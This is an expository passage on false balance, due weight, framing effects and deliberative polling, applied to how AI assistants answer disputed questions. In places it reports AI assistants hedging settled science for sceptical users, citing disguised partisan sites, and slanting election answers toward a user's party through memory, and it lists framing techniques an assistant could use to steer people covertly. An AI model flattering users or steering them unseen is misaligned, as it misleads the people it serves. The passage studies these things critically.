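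The researchers also looked at 367 articles about what to do and found that 78.20% balanced cautious, voluntary measures against urgent, mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too, because scientists broadly agreed that immediate and mandatory action was necessary. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that they mixed up what the science says with what people ought to do. This is a good objection, because climate scientists can estimate how much warming a policy would prevent, but how much people should pay now to prevent it is partly a question of values, on which scientists have no special authority. The 52.65% is therefore good evidence of false balance, but the 78.20% on its own is not.

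The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, said that Boykoff and Boykoff were in effect arguing for censorship. The institute was not a neutral critic, since they name it among the lobby groups that influenced US climate policy. It also overlooked the 35.29% of articles that reported both views and still made clear which had more support.

It is harder to tell whether the coverage misled anyone. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) argues that it can't have done much harm, because polls repeatedly found that Americans accepted the scientific consensus. But people can accept that the climate is changing and still underestimate how many scientists agree. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, about 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, while the public puts the figure at around 57–67%. Newspapers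 may have contributed to this gap, but counting articles cannot show that they did.

Coverage has since improved. McAllister and colleagues coded a sample of articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 articles that took a position on the causes of climate change, 90% reflected the scientific consensus, 150 (about 6%) were falsely balanced, and 113 (about 4%) denied or played down the human role. Accuracy fell to 82% in 2010, after hackers had released climate scientists' emails, and reached 96% in 2015. Some conservative papers did much worse. In Canada's *National Post*, only 71% of articles reflected the consensus. McAllister and colleagues conclude that people should stop citing the 2004 study as if it described current coverage.

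However, they coded only what articles said about causes, so their figures don't show whether coverage of policy changed. They also note that opponents of climate action have largely moved from denying the science to arguing against particular policies. Facts and values are harder to separate in such arguments, as they are in arguments about the pace of AI.

### What readers take from a pair of quotations

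Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether quoting experts from both sides misleads readers even when they are told exactly how many experts hold each view. In one experiment, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economics, with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. At least 86% of the panel agreed on two of the statements, and the economists were divided on the other two. Some participants saw only the percentages, while the rest also read a comment from one economist on each side, labelled by side.

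The comments made participants think the panel agreed less, but mainly on the two statements where nearly all the economists agreed. On those statements, participants who read the comments were also less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The dissenter's comment influenced them even though they could see from the table that the dissenter spoke for 2% or 4% of the panel.

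Koehler found the same pattern in three experiments with about 800 people, who estimated films' overall ratings from counts of good, mixed and bad reviews. When participants also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst, their estimates differed less between acclaimed and mediocre films. The effect was fairly small in two experiments (0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations) and larger in the third (0.59), where participants had to read each excerpt in order to rate it. The experiments don't show whether people forget that the researcher picked the dissenter on purpose or see two opinions and assume that reviewers are evenly split.

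They also focused on how far people thought the experts agreed, not on how the quotations changed people's own opinions, and they used subjects that few people feel strongly about. Imundo and Rapp (2021) used climate change and also tested the effect on personal beliefs. In three experiments, people who read contrarian claims thought that experts agreed less, even if the claims came with a consensus view, and whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. But when participants then read a statement about the weight of evidence, the drop disappeared, and some beliefs moved towards the consensus. The two researchers call such a statement "a promising way for journalists to accurately reflect expert consensus" in Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021).

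Koehler's participants also saw a kind of weight-of-evidence statement, in a table, and the quotations still affected them. The two results are compatible because a statement can make up for the damage a contrarian's quotation does, while people who read the same statement without the quotation would see even more agreement. A sentence that explains what the experts think may also work better than a row of percentages, though neither study compared the two.

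Giving the stronger side more speakers seems to work less well than warning viewers about false balance. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. In some versions three advocates of vaccination faced three opponents, and in others five faced one. The researchers found no evidence that the five-to-one line-up reduced the opponents' influence, even when every guest spoke. Warning viewers beforehand did reduce it. The participants were highly educated, many of them students, so the warning might be less effective for other people.

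Due weight usually means giving each position on a factual matter space in proportion to the evidence for it. These experiments suggest that proportionate space isn't enough. Readers may not notice that one view got four sentences and the other got one, so an assistant should also state how much support each view has.

### Due weight at the BBC and on Wikipedia

The BBC's charter requires "due impartiality" on controversial subjects, and the word "due" lets the broadcaster treat subjects differently. In 2010 the BBC Trust, then its governing body, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to examine the BBC's science coverage. The Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011) reports that Jones thought the coverage very good overall. But he found that programme makers sometimes applied the impartiality rules in an "over-rigid" way and gave "undue attention to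 marginal opinion", for example on the MMR vaccine, genetically modified crops and climate change. The Trust agreed that programmes should not give opinion and evidence equal weight, but said they should still include critical voices and scrutinise research because, as Jones put it, "the expert is sometimes wrong".

Physics World reported that Jones wanted broadcasters to match a scientist with somebody qualified to disagree, not with a politician or an activist. That makes sense when the question is how much the planet will warm. The BBC's managers replied that the social or political context of a story sometimes justifies including people who aren't experts. This is also reasonable, because a farmer with no special knowledge of the climate still knows a good deal about what a fuel tax would do to a farm.

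New guidelines and training did not fix the problem quickly. In March 2014 Jones said the BBC was still making the same mistakes, according to *'BBC News sticking two fingers up to management'* (Ponsford, 2014). *A dangerous balancing act* notes that a follow-up review that year found his main criticism "still resonates today".

Wikipedia has a more mechanical rule. Editors must cover the significant views in reliable published sources, in proportion to their prominence there. The number of editors or members of the public who hold a view doesn't matter. General articles leave out views held by only a tiny minority, so the article on the Earth doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat one. The rule gives editors who disagree something they can check together. It works less well on new subjects, because good sources take years to accumulate. Much of the argument about pacing AI appears in essays,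 newsletters and company statements, and counting those would mostly measure who publishes a lot.

### Who decides the weights?

Both rules still depend on someone's judgement. Somebody at the BBC has to decide which opinions are marginal, and somebody at Wikipedia has to decide which sources are reliable. A person who distrusts those institutions has no reason to accept how much weight they give each view. Anyone can at least check equal room by measuring the space each side gets.

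Equal room also requires judgement, because someone has to choose which two sides to include and who speaks for them. But due weight makes this judgement visible, so people can argue with it. An assistant can help by saying where its weights come from ("this is from a vote of 40 economists" or "this is my reading of five papers"), so users can reject the source if they have grounds to.

Even accurate weights will not satisfy everyone. In a 1985 experiment, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television reports about the 1982 massacre in Beirut's refugee camps. Each group thought the reports were biased against its side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, and it is another reason not to treat approval as a measure of accuracy. Complaints from both sides do not prove that an answer is fair either, since a wrong answer can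 also annoy everybody.

In each conversation, an assistant faces pressure from the user to give both sides equal room. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks how vaccines cause autism. In the bad answer, the model mentions "various theories" and calls the scientific picture "complex and still debated". This hedging makes a settled question look open, even though the model never claims that vaccines cause autism. In the good answer, the model says that scientists strongly reject the link and that the original study was retracted for fraud.

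Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested how often sceptical users push models into this kind of hedging. Three small open models, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, gave 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution to users who ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. None of the models drifted into false balance. On climate change, Llama asserted the consensus about three times as much when the user was strongly sceptical. But it rebutted vaccine myths less firmly with sceptical users, and it stated basic climate facts less firmly over five turns of growing scepticism. These models are far smaller than the leading assistants of 2026, so the results may not carry over to them. Still, the results suggest that developers should test long conversations and several subjects, because a model that is firm in one answer about the climate may be less firm later in the conversation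 or on another subject.

### From settled science to forecasts

Questions about the future of AI rarely have a 97% consensus. The two-month estimate for the proposed waiting period, for example, comes from a single group's model. An answer that gave both sides equal room would present the view that the waiting period would gain vital time alongside the view that it would achieve nothing, and the user would learn only that people disagree.

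It is better to give the spread of estimates than only the two extremes. In an invented example, ten groups estimate the delay. Seven say one to three months, two say none and one says a year. Quoting only the lowest and highest would suggest that nobody has any idea. The assistant should say that most estimates fall between one and three months, and explain what the outliers assume. If the estimates form two clusters, with five at no delay and five at a year, it should describe both, because no group predicted the six-month average. It should also check whether the groups worked independently, because seven estimates based on the same model deserve little more weight than one.

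An assistant can use track records to help decide whose estimates deserve more weight. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave ten events an 80% chance each, eight of which happened, scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16. Somebody who said 50% every time would score 0.25. A good score on short-range questions is only weak evidence of skill at predicting a treaty ten years away, but it is probably better evidence than a job title. If a forecaster has no track record, the assistant should say so and name the forecaster's employer.

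Counting experts does not settle questions of value. If 90% of AI researchers thought earlier cures were worth a 2% risk of catastrophe, a user would learn what risk the researchers are willing to take, but not whether it is worth taking. Most practical questions involve both facts and values. When asked whether to halt AI development, an assistant can give due weight to estimates of how long safety research will take, and comparable room to different views about how much risk is acceptable.

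### One question answered twice

A user might ask whether a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars. Koehler's panel consists of economists from elite US universities who differ in field, region and politics. Of those who gave an opinion on this question, 93% agreed that the tax would be cheaper, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed.

An answer that gives both sides equal room might read: "Economists disagree about this. Supporters say that a carbon tax gives everyone a reason to find the cheapest way to cut emissions. Critics say that no carbon tax large enough to solve the problem is feasible worldwide. Both policies have strengths and weaknesses."

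With due weight, it might read: "Economists think the answer is almost certainly yes. In a vote of leading US economists more than ten years ago, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed. The main reason is that a tax rewards any cut in emissions, while fuel-economy rules affect only cars. Whether your country should have a carbon tax also depends on who would pay and how much you think people today owe to people in the future."

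Each sentence about supporters and critics in the first answer is accurate, since both reasons come from panel members' comments. But the critic never said that fuel-economy rules would be cheaper. That economist called both approaches ineffective, which answers a different question, and pairing the two comments makes it look like a rebuttal. The second answer gives the age of the vote, because opinion may have changed, and leaves out the dissenter's argument. An assistant could add that argument for a user who wants the other side, but given Koehler's results, it should say in the same sentence that very few economists took that side.

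The same panel was much less sure whether information technology and automation were a central reason why typical US wages had stagnated. On that statement, 40% agreed, 24% disagreed and 35% were uncertain. Here due weight and equal room lead to similar answers, except that a paragraph for each side would leave out the uncertain economists. Somebody worried about their job might well want to know that about a third of the experts were uncertain.

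## How can an assistant steer people without stating a view?

An answer can be accurate and give every position its due weight but still be slanted, because any wording, order or choice of examples may help one side more than another. A framing effect occurs when people judge the same matter differently because of how it is described. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a user who sees only one version has nothing to compare it with.

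### Gains and losses

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the first. Another 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first. The programmes were the same in both versions, since saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die.

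Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life makes less difference to them than the one before. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the felt size of a gain or loss grows with the square root of the number of lives. When the options are described in terms of people "saved", the reference point is everyone dying. Saving 200 people for certain then feels worth √200, or about 14, and the gamble feels worth a third of √600, or about 8, so people take the certain option. When the options are described in terms of people who "die", the reference point is nobody dying. Then 400 certain deaths feel as bad as √400, or 20, and the gamble feels as bad as two-thirds of √600, or about 16, so people gamble.

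People also mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, so an assistant could steer them by choosing which of the two to describe. For example, the proposed waiting period for AI companies would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, according to one model. An assistant could present this delay as a gain by telling the user, "The waiting period would give people about two more months to prepare for automated AI research." Or it could present the same delay as a loss by saying, "The waiting period would make people go without the benefits of automated AI research for about two more months."

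Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from framing effects. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians as among the students. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) also cites a study in which physicians' preferences between surgery and radiation for lung cancer varied with whether they read about the chance of dying or the chance of surviving. Still, somebody who has followed the AI debate for years may be harder to move than the students, who were answering a short classroom questionnaire about an imaginary disease.

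People also find a reduction in risk more attractive when it is described as eliminating a smaller risk. In an unpublished study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people considered a vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. They liked it better when told that it fully protected against one of two equally common strains than when told that it worked in half of all cases. Suppose that stolen models and accidents each made up half the risk from AI, and that a law would stop every theft. An assistant could accurately say either that the law would eliminate the risk from stolen models or that it would leave half the total risk in place, but the first description makes the law sound better.

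An assistant can also steer people by choosing which total they compare a number with. Tversky and Kahneman found that 68% of people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% would if the calculator cost $125. If a forecaster expected AI research to be fully automated in 20 months, an assistant could describe a two-month waiting period as adding "only two months" or "10% to the time left for safety work".

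### Which future counts as normal

People tend to favour whatever they take to be the status quo. Bostrom and Ord call this status quo bias when the preference is irrational, meaning that someone wrongly judges an option better because it is the status quo. They describe an experiment in which participants chose how to invest an inheritance. An investment became much more popular when participants were told that much of the money was already in it, although switching would have cost almost nothing.

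In another study, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had much more reliable service than the other. Of that group, 60.2% chose to keep their service and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable group's service. Some customers may have had good reasons to keep what they had, since people who often lose power may have learned to cope with it. Bostrom and Ord accept that irrationality is hard to prove, and base their case on the whole body of such studies.

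It isn't obvious what the status quo is in AI development. It could be the rapid progress companies are making now, in which case a waiting period is an interruption. It could also be the technology people live with now, and then building something far more capable is the departure. An assistant that asks "Should the government interrupt AI development?" has chosen the first reading, which helps supporters of full speed. Asking "Should companies be allowed to build systems far more capable than today's?" assumes the second and helps supporters of a halt. Few users would notice that the assistant had made a choice.

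### Order, options and words

The order of two arguments can matter even within one sentence. "Pacing would give safety researchers more time, but China might catch up" leaves the reader thinking about China. Swapping the two clauses leaves the reader thinking about safety, partly because English speakers usually put the point they think is more important after "but".

The list of options can make the same proposal look cautious or permissive. If an assistant asks "Should companies go at full speed or accept a waiting period?", the waiting period is the more cautious option. If it asks "Should companies accept a waiting period or stop?", the waiting period is the more permissive one. People also often prefer an option between two others, which psychologists call the compromise effect, so an assistant that lists full speed, a waiting period and a halt probably steers some people toward the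 waiting period. Leaving out one of the extremes to prevent this would be worse, since people hold all three positions.

Loaded terms are easier to spot. An assistant could describe the tests and waiting periods in Amodei's proposals as "safety checks for new models" or as "regulatory hurdles for new models". Some labels change the reference point people use to make a comparison. When American shops wanted to charge more for paying by credit card, the card industry asked them to call the difference a "cash discount" rather than a "credit-card surcharge". Tversky and Kahneman explain that customers would rather give up a discount than pay a surcharge, even though the label changes neither price.

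The length of a description can also influence readers, in a direction that depends on what the added words describe. "A halt would need an agreement with China" makes a halt sound hard but possible. "A halt would need an agreement with China, inspections in both countries, a way to track advanced chips and a plan for dealing with cheats" makes it sound much harder. The longer sentence is more informative, so shortening it would be a poor remedy. But an assistant that lists every obstacle to a halt and only briefly sums up the obstacles to winning a race slants the comparison against a halt, even if every word is accurate.

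Vivid examples also steer people. "Going slower could give officials time to stop a terrorist from using AI to make a deadly virus" favours pacing. "Going slower could mean that a child with leukaemia dies a month before the cure arrives" favours speed. Bostrom and Ord suggest that people may find it easier to vividly imagine the harms of a technology like human enhancement than its benefits. If the same is true of AI, giving one vivid example for each side may not have a balanced effect, and the benefits may need more explanation.

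### Hearing both frames

Most framing experiments show each person only one version, but people in a public debate usually hear several. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people arguments for and against a proposal to limit urban growth, after checking which arguments people found strong. One strong argument, such as the need to protect open space, could shift opinion considerably when people read it alone, but the effects largely cancelled out when they also read a strong opposing argument, such as the economic cost. An argument's strength mattered more than repetition, and a weak argument could backfire when it appeared next to a strong opposing one.

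This is fairly good news for an assistant that presents both sides together. But "strong" here means that people found the argument persuasive, which doesn't make it true. An assistant that pairs the best argument for a halt with a weak one for full speed will still steer the user, and may hurt the case for full speed more than leaving the weak argument out would.

The timing of arguments also matters. In a later study, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when people read opposing arguments weeks apart, they tended to side with the most recent one. The assistant therefore shouldn't rely on the user hearing the other side later.

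Chong and Druckman's frames, unlike Tversky and Kahneman's, also differ in the information they give. Both versions of the disease problem contain the same information, so anyone whose choice depends on the wording has made a mistake. The need for open space and the cost of housing are different considerations, and it can be reasonable to change one's mind after hearing about one of them. When an assistant mentions only some considerations, the problem is that the user never gets to weigh the rest.

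### Sources that look like local news

An assistant that searches the web also steers people through the sources it picks. On the pace of AI, it could tell the user that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies have asked for the means to slow development, or that the man who built the Trump administration's AI policy opposes requiring government approval for new models. Both statements are accurate and come from sources that sound authoritative.

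A bigger problem arises when the assistant's source is disguised advocacy. In September 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of how seven chatbots answered election questions. The questions involved twelve partisan websites made to look like local newspapers, six leaning left and six leaning right. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

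| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages come from about 24 answers for each chatbot. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok (17 answers against 7) is unlikely to be chance, but Claude and Gemini differ by only two answers. Because NewsGuard built its questions around particular sites, the share could well be lower for election questions in general. NewsGuard also sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it profits if people worry about this.

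Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in the period. If that explains the difference, the imbalance came from the volume of material and not from a political bias in the chatbots, and any group could get the same advantage by publishing more. Running a website costs less than supplying a sceptic, which is how the lobbies got into climate coverage, but the method is similar.

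NPR, the American public radio network, then found the problem in a separate test. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT was citing sites of unknown origin that targeted key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When NPR asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and praised his "detailed published affordability plan". It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

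In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint project with NewsGuard, chatbots failed less often than search engines. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search results linked to them. But search results show several publishers side by side, while a chatbot combines its sources into a single account, and the reader may never look at who wrote them.

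### Answers that depend on the user

ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations and tailor its answers to them, so two people who ask the same question can get answers with different slants. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports a test of this from just before the November 2026 midterms. Most audits send questions to a model through a programming interface, where it has no information about the user. The Princeton team instead recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races, and had them install a browser extension that asked the questions from their own accounts.

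The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One was which Senate candidate in Texas a voter should choose if living costs mattered most to them. The extension submitted each question to ChatGPT four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants told the researchers their party and how they intended to vote, but the researchers never shared this with ChatGPT. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no information about whether memory had been on.

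ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. By asking twice in each setting, the researchers could compare two answers without memory to see how much the slant varies by chance. The difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without exceeded this chance variation by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

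This effect is very small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an answer with memory would be kinder to the user's party than one without it about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. If the shift is the same for both parties, memory creates a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations between the answers Democrats and Republicans get. Nobody would notice this in a single conversation. It could still matter for someone who asks about politics every week, since each answer would tend to lean the same way. The audit did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's views.

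AI judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. The researchers also found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise. A developer who checked only for endorsements would have missed nearly all of the slant.

Some of this emphasis may be useful. A user who has often asked about rising rents presumably wants to hear about housing, and if one party talks more about housing, a relevant answer will lean towards that party. The audit can't distinguish this kind of relevance from flattery. The judges also add some uncertainty. The researchers compared answers with and without memory, which would mostly cancel out a judge's steady political lean, but a judge might infer a user's politics from a detail in the answer and rate the answer accordingly.

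The researchers call the analysis preliminary and say the numbers may change. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, reports that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology team studying the same question said it was too early for definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy. Adam Berinsky, one of the team's leaders, still warned voters against treating AI as a neutral source.

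Turning memory off is an easy precaution, but it won't remove every influence. The Princeton researchers note that models can often still see a user's full name, rough location and usage data. Turning memory off also won't correct a slant in the answers that all users get.

### Showing two frames

An assistant can counter a framing effect by giving the user both versions: "The waiting period would give people two more months to prepare, and it would also delay any benefits by two months." This works best when comparing the versions makes the right choice obvious. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices to make together. Most chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and most chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. 73% chose both of these options, and only 3% chose both alternatives. The researchers then showed another 86 people each pair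 combined into a single gamble. The popular pair gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while the unpopular pair gave the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. All 86 chose the unpopular pair.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people would need computational aids to combine complicated real decisions in this way, and an assistant can do the sums. But calculation can't resolve the disease problem. Somebody who sees both versions may realise that their preference depends on the wording and still not know which preference to give up. The assistant can then only tell them that their view is less settled than it seemed. It also can't show every version of an answer, because an answer that involves eight choices of wording, order and emphasis, with two reasonable options for each, has 256 possible versions.

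Randomising the order of the arguments takes less work. Stray and colleagues did this in their balanced answers so that neither side gained on average from coming first. But each user still sees only one order, so randomising evens out the effect of order across users without removing it for any of them. It also doesn't help when the list leaves out an option.

When a term is loaded, the assistant can look for a description that both sides would accept. "A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days" is longer than "safety check" or "regulatory hurdle", but Amodei and Sacks could both use it. This is harder when the dispute is partly about the word itself. Even "slow down", which most people would call neutral, implies that the present speed is normal.

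Sources need a different remedy. The assistant should tell people who publishes them. If it cites the Alaska Independent, it could add that American Independent Media is behind the site, as a local newspaper had reported before NewsGuard's audit. But this only works if somebody has identified the publisher, and NPR could not find out who ran the sites that ChatGPT cited in the House races. The assistant can then at least say that the publisher is unknown, or look for another source.

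### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to detect status quo bias. The test is to ask someone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad whether changing it in the other direction would also be bad. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present value is better than any nearby. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation, because a quantity can usually take many values and only a few of them are better than everything close to them. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few.

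Suppose the user opposes a waiting period that would delay automated AI research by two months. The assistant could ask, "Would you support a subsidy that brought it forward by two months?" A user who says yes wants AI sooner and isn't showing status quo bias, but one who says no has to explain why the present pace is about right.

Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to give such an explanation. The first is that some process has already tuned the quantity, as evolution has tuned the size of the human heart. This seems weak for AI, because competition and the supply of chips largely set the pace, and neither is tuned to balance risks and benefits. The second is that the change itself would take too much money and effort. For example, it might be sensible for the United States to keep its old units of measurement even if metric ones are better. A new law would also take money and effort to write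 and enforce. The third is that a change in either direction carries more risk than it is worth. A user might fear that going slower would help China and that going faster would cause accidents, which is a reasonable answer if they can support both fears. The fourth appeals to an ethics that counts only benefits to people who already exist or will exist anyway. This fits Bostrom and Ord's subject, raising human intelligence, better than it fits a two-month change in the pace of AI.

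They also offer a double reversal test, which takes into account the disruption that change itself can cause. For example, suppose a chip shortage threatens to slow AI development, and the government makes data centres easier to build to keep the pace the same. When the shortage ends, development is about to go faster than before. Should the government bring back the old building rules to prevent this? A user who says no has accepted a faster pace, so their earlier opposition to speeding up may have come from attachment to the status quo.

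The test is less useful for a halt, which is a large change. Bostrom and Ord say the test is less conclusive about large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one than a narrow range. Someone can consistently reject both a complete halt and a tenfold acceleration without claiming that the present pace is exactly right.

An assistant could also use the test to steer people. Bostrom and Ord used it to argue that the case for enhancing human intelligence is much stronger than people commonly realise. If an assistant put the test only to users who oppose a waiting period, it would push them towards pacing while appearing only to ask questions. It should also test users who oppose speeding up, by asking whether they would oppose slowing down too.

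## What does deliberative polling show about informing people without directing them?

Long before AI assistants existed, political scientists were trying to inform people about disputed questions without steering them. One of their best-tested methods is the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they read balanced briefings, discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised it in 1988. Organisers have since held more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*.

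### From the first survey to the second

An ordinary poll mostly records quick reactions. Few people study tax policy in depth, because one person's opinion rarely changes the outcome. Political scientists call this "rational ignorance". Fishkin wanted to know what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider a question properly. A deliberative poll has five steps.

1. A polling organisation draws a random sample that represents the population and asks its members about a set of proposals, often on a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly in favour).
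2. The organisers send the participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. The organisers randomly divide the participants into small groups, and a moderator takes each group through the proposals.
4. Each group agrees on questions, and a panel of experts who disagree with one another answers them in front of all the participants.
5. The participants answer the original survey again, in confidence.

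Some polls also have a control group, which answers both surveys without deliberating. Without one, the organisers can't tell whether opinions changed because of the deliberation, because of news in the meantime, or because people think harder about a question after being asked it.

The results that Stanford University has published include large changes in several political directions.

| Poll | Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
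| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea, 2011 | Humanitarian aid to North Korea should continue regardless of the nuclear issue | 43% | 78% |
| Britain, 2010 | Politicians and officials should fully disclose their communications with lobbyists | 89% | 59% |
| Hungary, 2008 | The market should be as open as possible | 36% | 51% |
| Hungary, 2008 | The government should spend more on public services even if taxes rise | 26% | 34% |
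| Bulgaria, 2007 | The Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods | 43% | 21% |
| Bulgaria, 2007 | Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease that affect everyone | 60% | 69% |

The Hungarians became keener on both open markets and public spending, so the method doesn't seem to push everyone left or everyone right. But Stanford selected these results, and its centre collects fees from the trademark on the method's name, so it has a reason to show the method at its best.

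### How organisers vet a briefing

In September 2021, 962 Americans took part in America in One Room: Climate and Energy, an online deliberative poll about how the United States could reach "net zero", the point at which a country removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. The results were ready before that year's climate summit in Glasgow, according to Stanford University's *America in One Room*.

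The participants' briefing book was the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Climate and Energy* (2021). Each part starts with background, then lists the proposals in a table with arguments for and against. One proposal was to eliminate emissions from coal, ideally by 2035. One argument for it was that coal produces more greenhouse gas per unit of energy than any other source. One argument against it was that many coal jobs are in poorer areas with little other work at similar wages.

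The organisers wrote that experts with different perspectives had vetted the book for balance and accuracy. The advisers included people from the oil company Shell, the oil-services firm Baker Hughes, the California Business Roundtable, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Citizens' Climate Lobby. The book lists them all, with a note that their help was not an endorsement. Voice of the People, which publishes findings on what Americans think about policy, describes the reviewers of Stanford's briefings as a bipartisan oversight committee.

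This kind of vetting resembles the test of equal approval, except that the people who approve know the subject. An oil industry lobbyist can spot a missing argument about fuel prices that most voters would overlook.

The book uses its two columns for proposals, where the dispute is about what to do. It does not give both sides equal room on questions of fact. It reports that 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity is raising temperatures, and it has no column for those who disagree.

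The vetting did not remove every slant. The organisers used net zero as the reference point because most nations had already adopted it, and all four energy mixes that participants compared would reach it by 2050. Participants could still reject that date, and one proposal was to leave the transition to the free market. But anyone who doubted that net zero was worth the cost had to argue against how the whole book was organised. The experiments on reference points suggest that this matters.

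The quality of the arguments also varies. One argument for reaching net zero by 2050 is that the world may otherwise pass a point of no return. An argument opposite it is that people predict disaster every decade, "yet we are still here". A better argument against the target is that Americans could lose jobs if other large emitters don't commit to the same timetable. Chong and Druckman found that a weak argument can hurt its own side when it appears next to a strong opposing one. A reviewer who really opposed the target would presumably have asked for a stronger argument than the one about failed predictions.

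### What moderators may say

Moderators make sure that everyone gets a chance to speak and that nobody takes over. Spada and Vreeland (2013) explain in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* that deliberative polls use professional moderators who are instructed to stay neutral and not to force a consensus. They may invite a quiet participant to speak or move the group on to the next proposal, but they may not back one side. Moderators have more freedom in participatory budgeting, where residents help decide how a city spends its money. There, they sometimes reframe what people said, add information or openly support an option.

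The climate poll's 104 groups had no human moderators. They used software that Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, describe as a platform on which groups moderate themselves. Participants queue to speak for up to 45 seconds at a time. The software nudges people who haven't spoken and intervenes when someone uses uncivil language. It also polls participants on whether they have covered the arguments for and against a proposal and are ready to move on. At the end, it helps the group choose its two most important questions for the experts. Participants rated the software at least as highly as participants in other polls had rated human moderators.

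That comparison is between different events, so other differences between them could explain the result. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by randomly assigning 671 people in Finland to discuss drug policy and fuel prices face to face with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with an automated one. They expected opinions to change in the same way in all three groups.

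The automated moderator stays neutral by managing turns and timing and never discussing the subject. It doesn't even draft a joint statement for the group, as some AI mediators do. A chatbot can't easily copy this, because someone who asks it about nuclear power wants to hear about nuclear power. The chatbot has to fill the roles of the briefing's writers, the moderator, the panel of experts and the other participants, and the moderator's rule of silence applies to only one of those roles.

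### A neutral procedure that moved opinion one way

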